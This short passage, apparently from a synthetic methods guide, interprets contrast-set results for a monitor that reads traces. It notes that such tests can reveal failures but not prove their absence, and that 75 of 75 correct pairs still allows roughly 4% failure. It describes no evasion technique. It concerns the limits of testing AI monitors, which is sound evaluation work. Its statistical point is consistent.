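| It does well on pairs but no better than before on unedited traces | It has learned the paired test, with no demonstrated benefit in use |
| It improves on new pairs, label-preserving edits and unedited traces | It probably uses the tested facts more reliably than before |

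Even the best of these results applies only to the facts and edits in the test. Gardner and colleagues point out that a contrast set can reveal a failure but can't prove that a model has none, because nobody can write every relevant edit. Because the sample is also small, a monitor that gets 75 out of 75 pairs right could still fail on up to about 4% of similar pairs, at 95% confidence.
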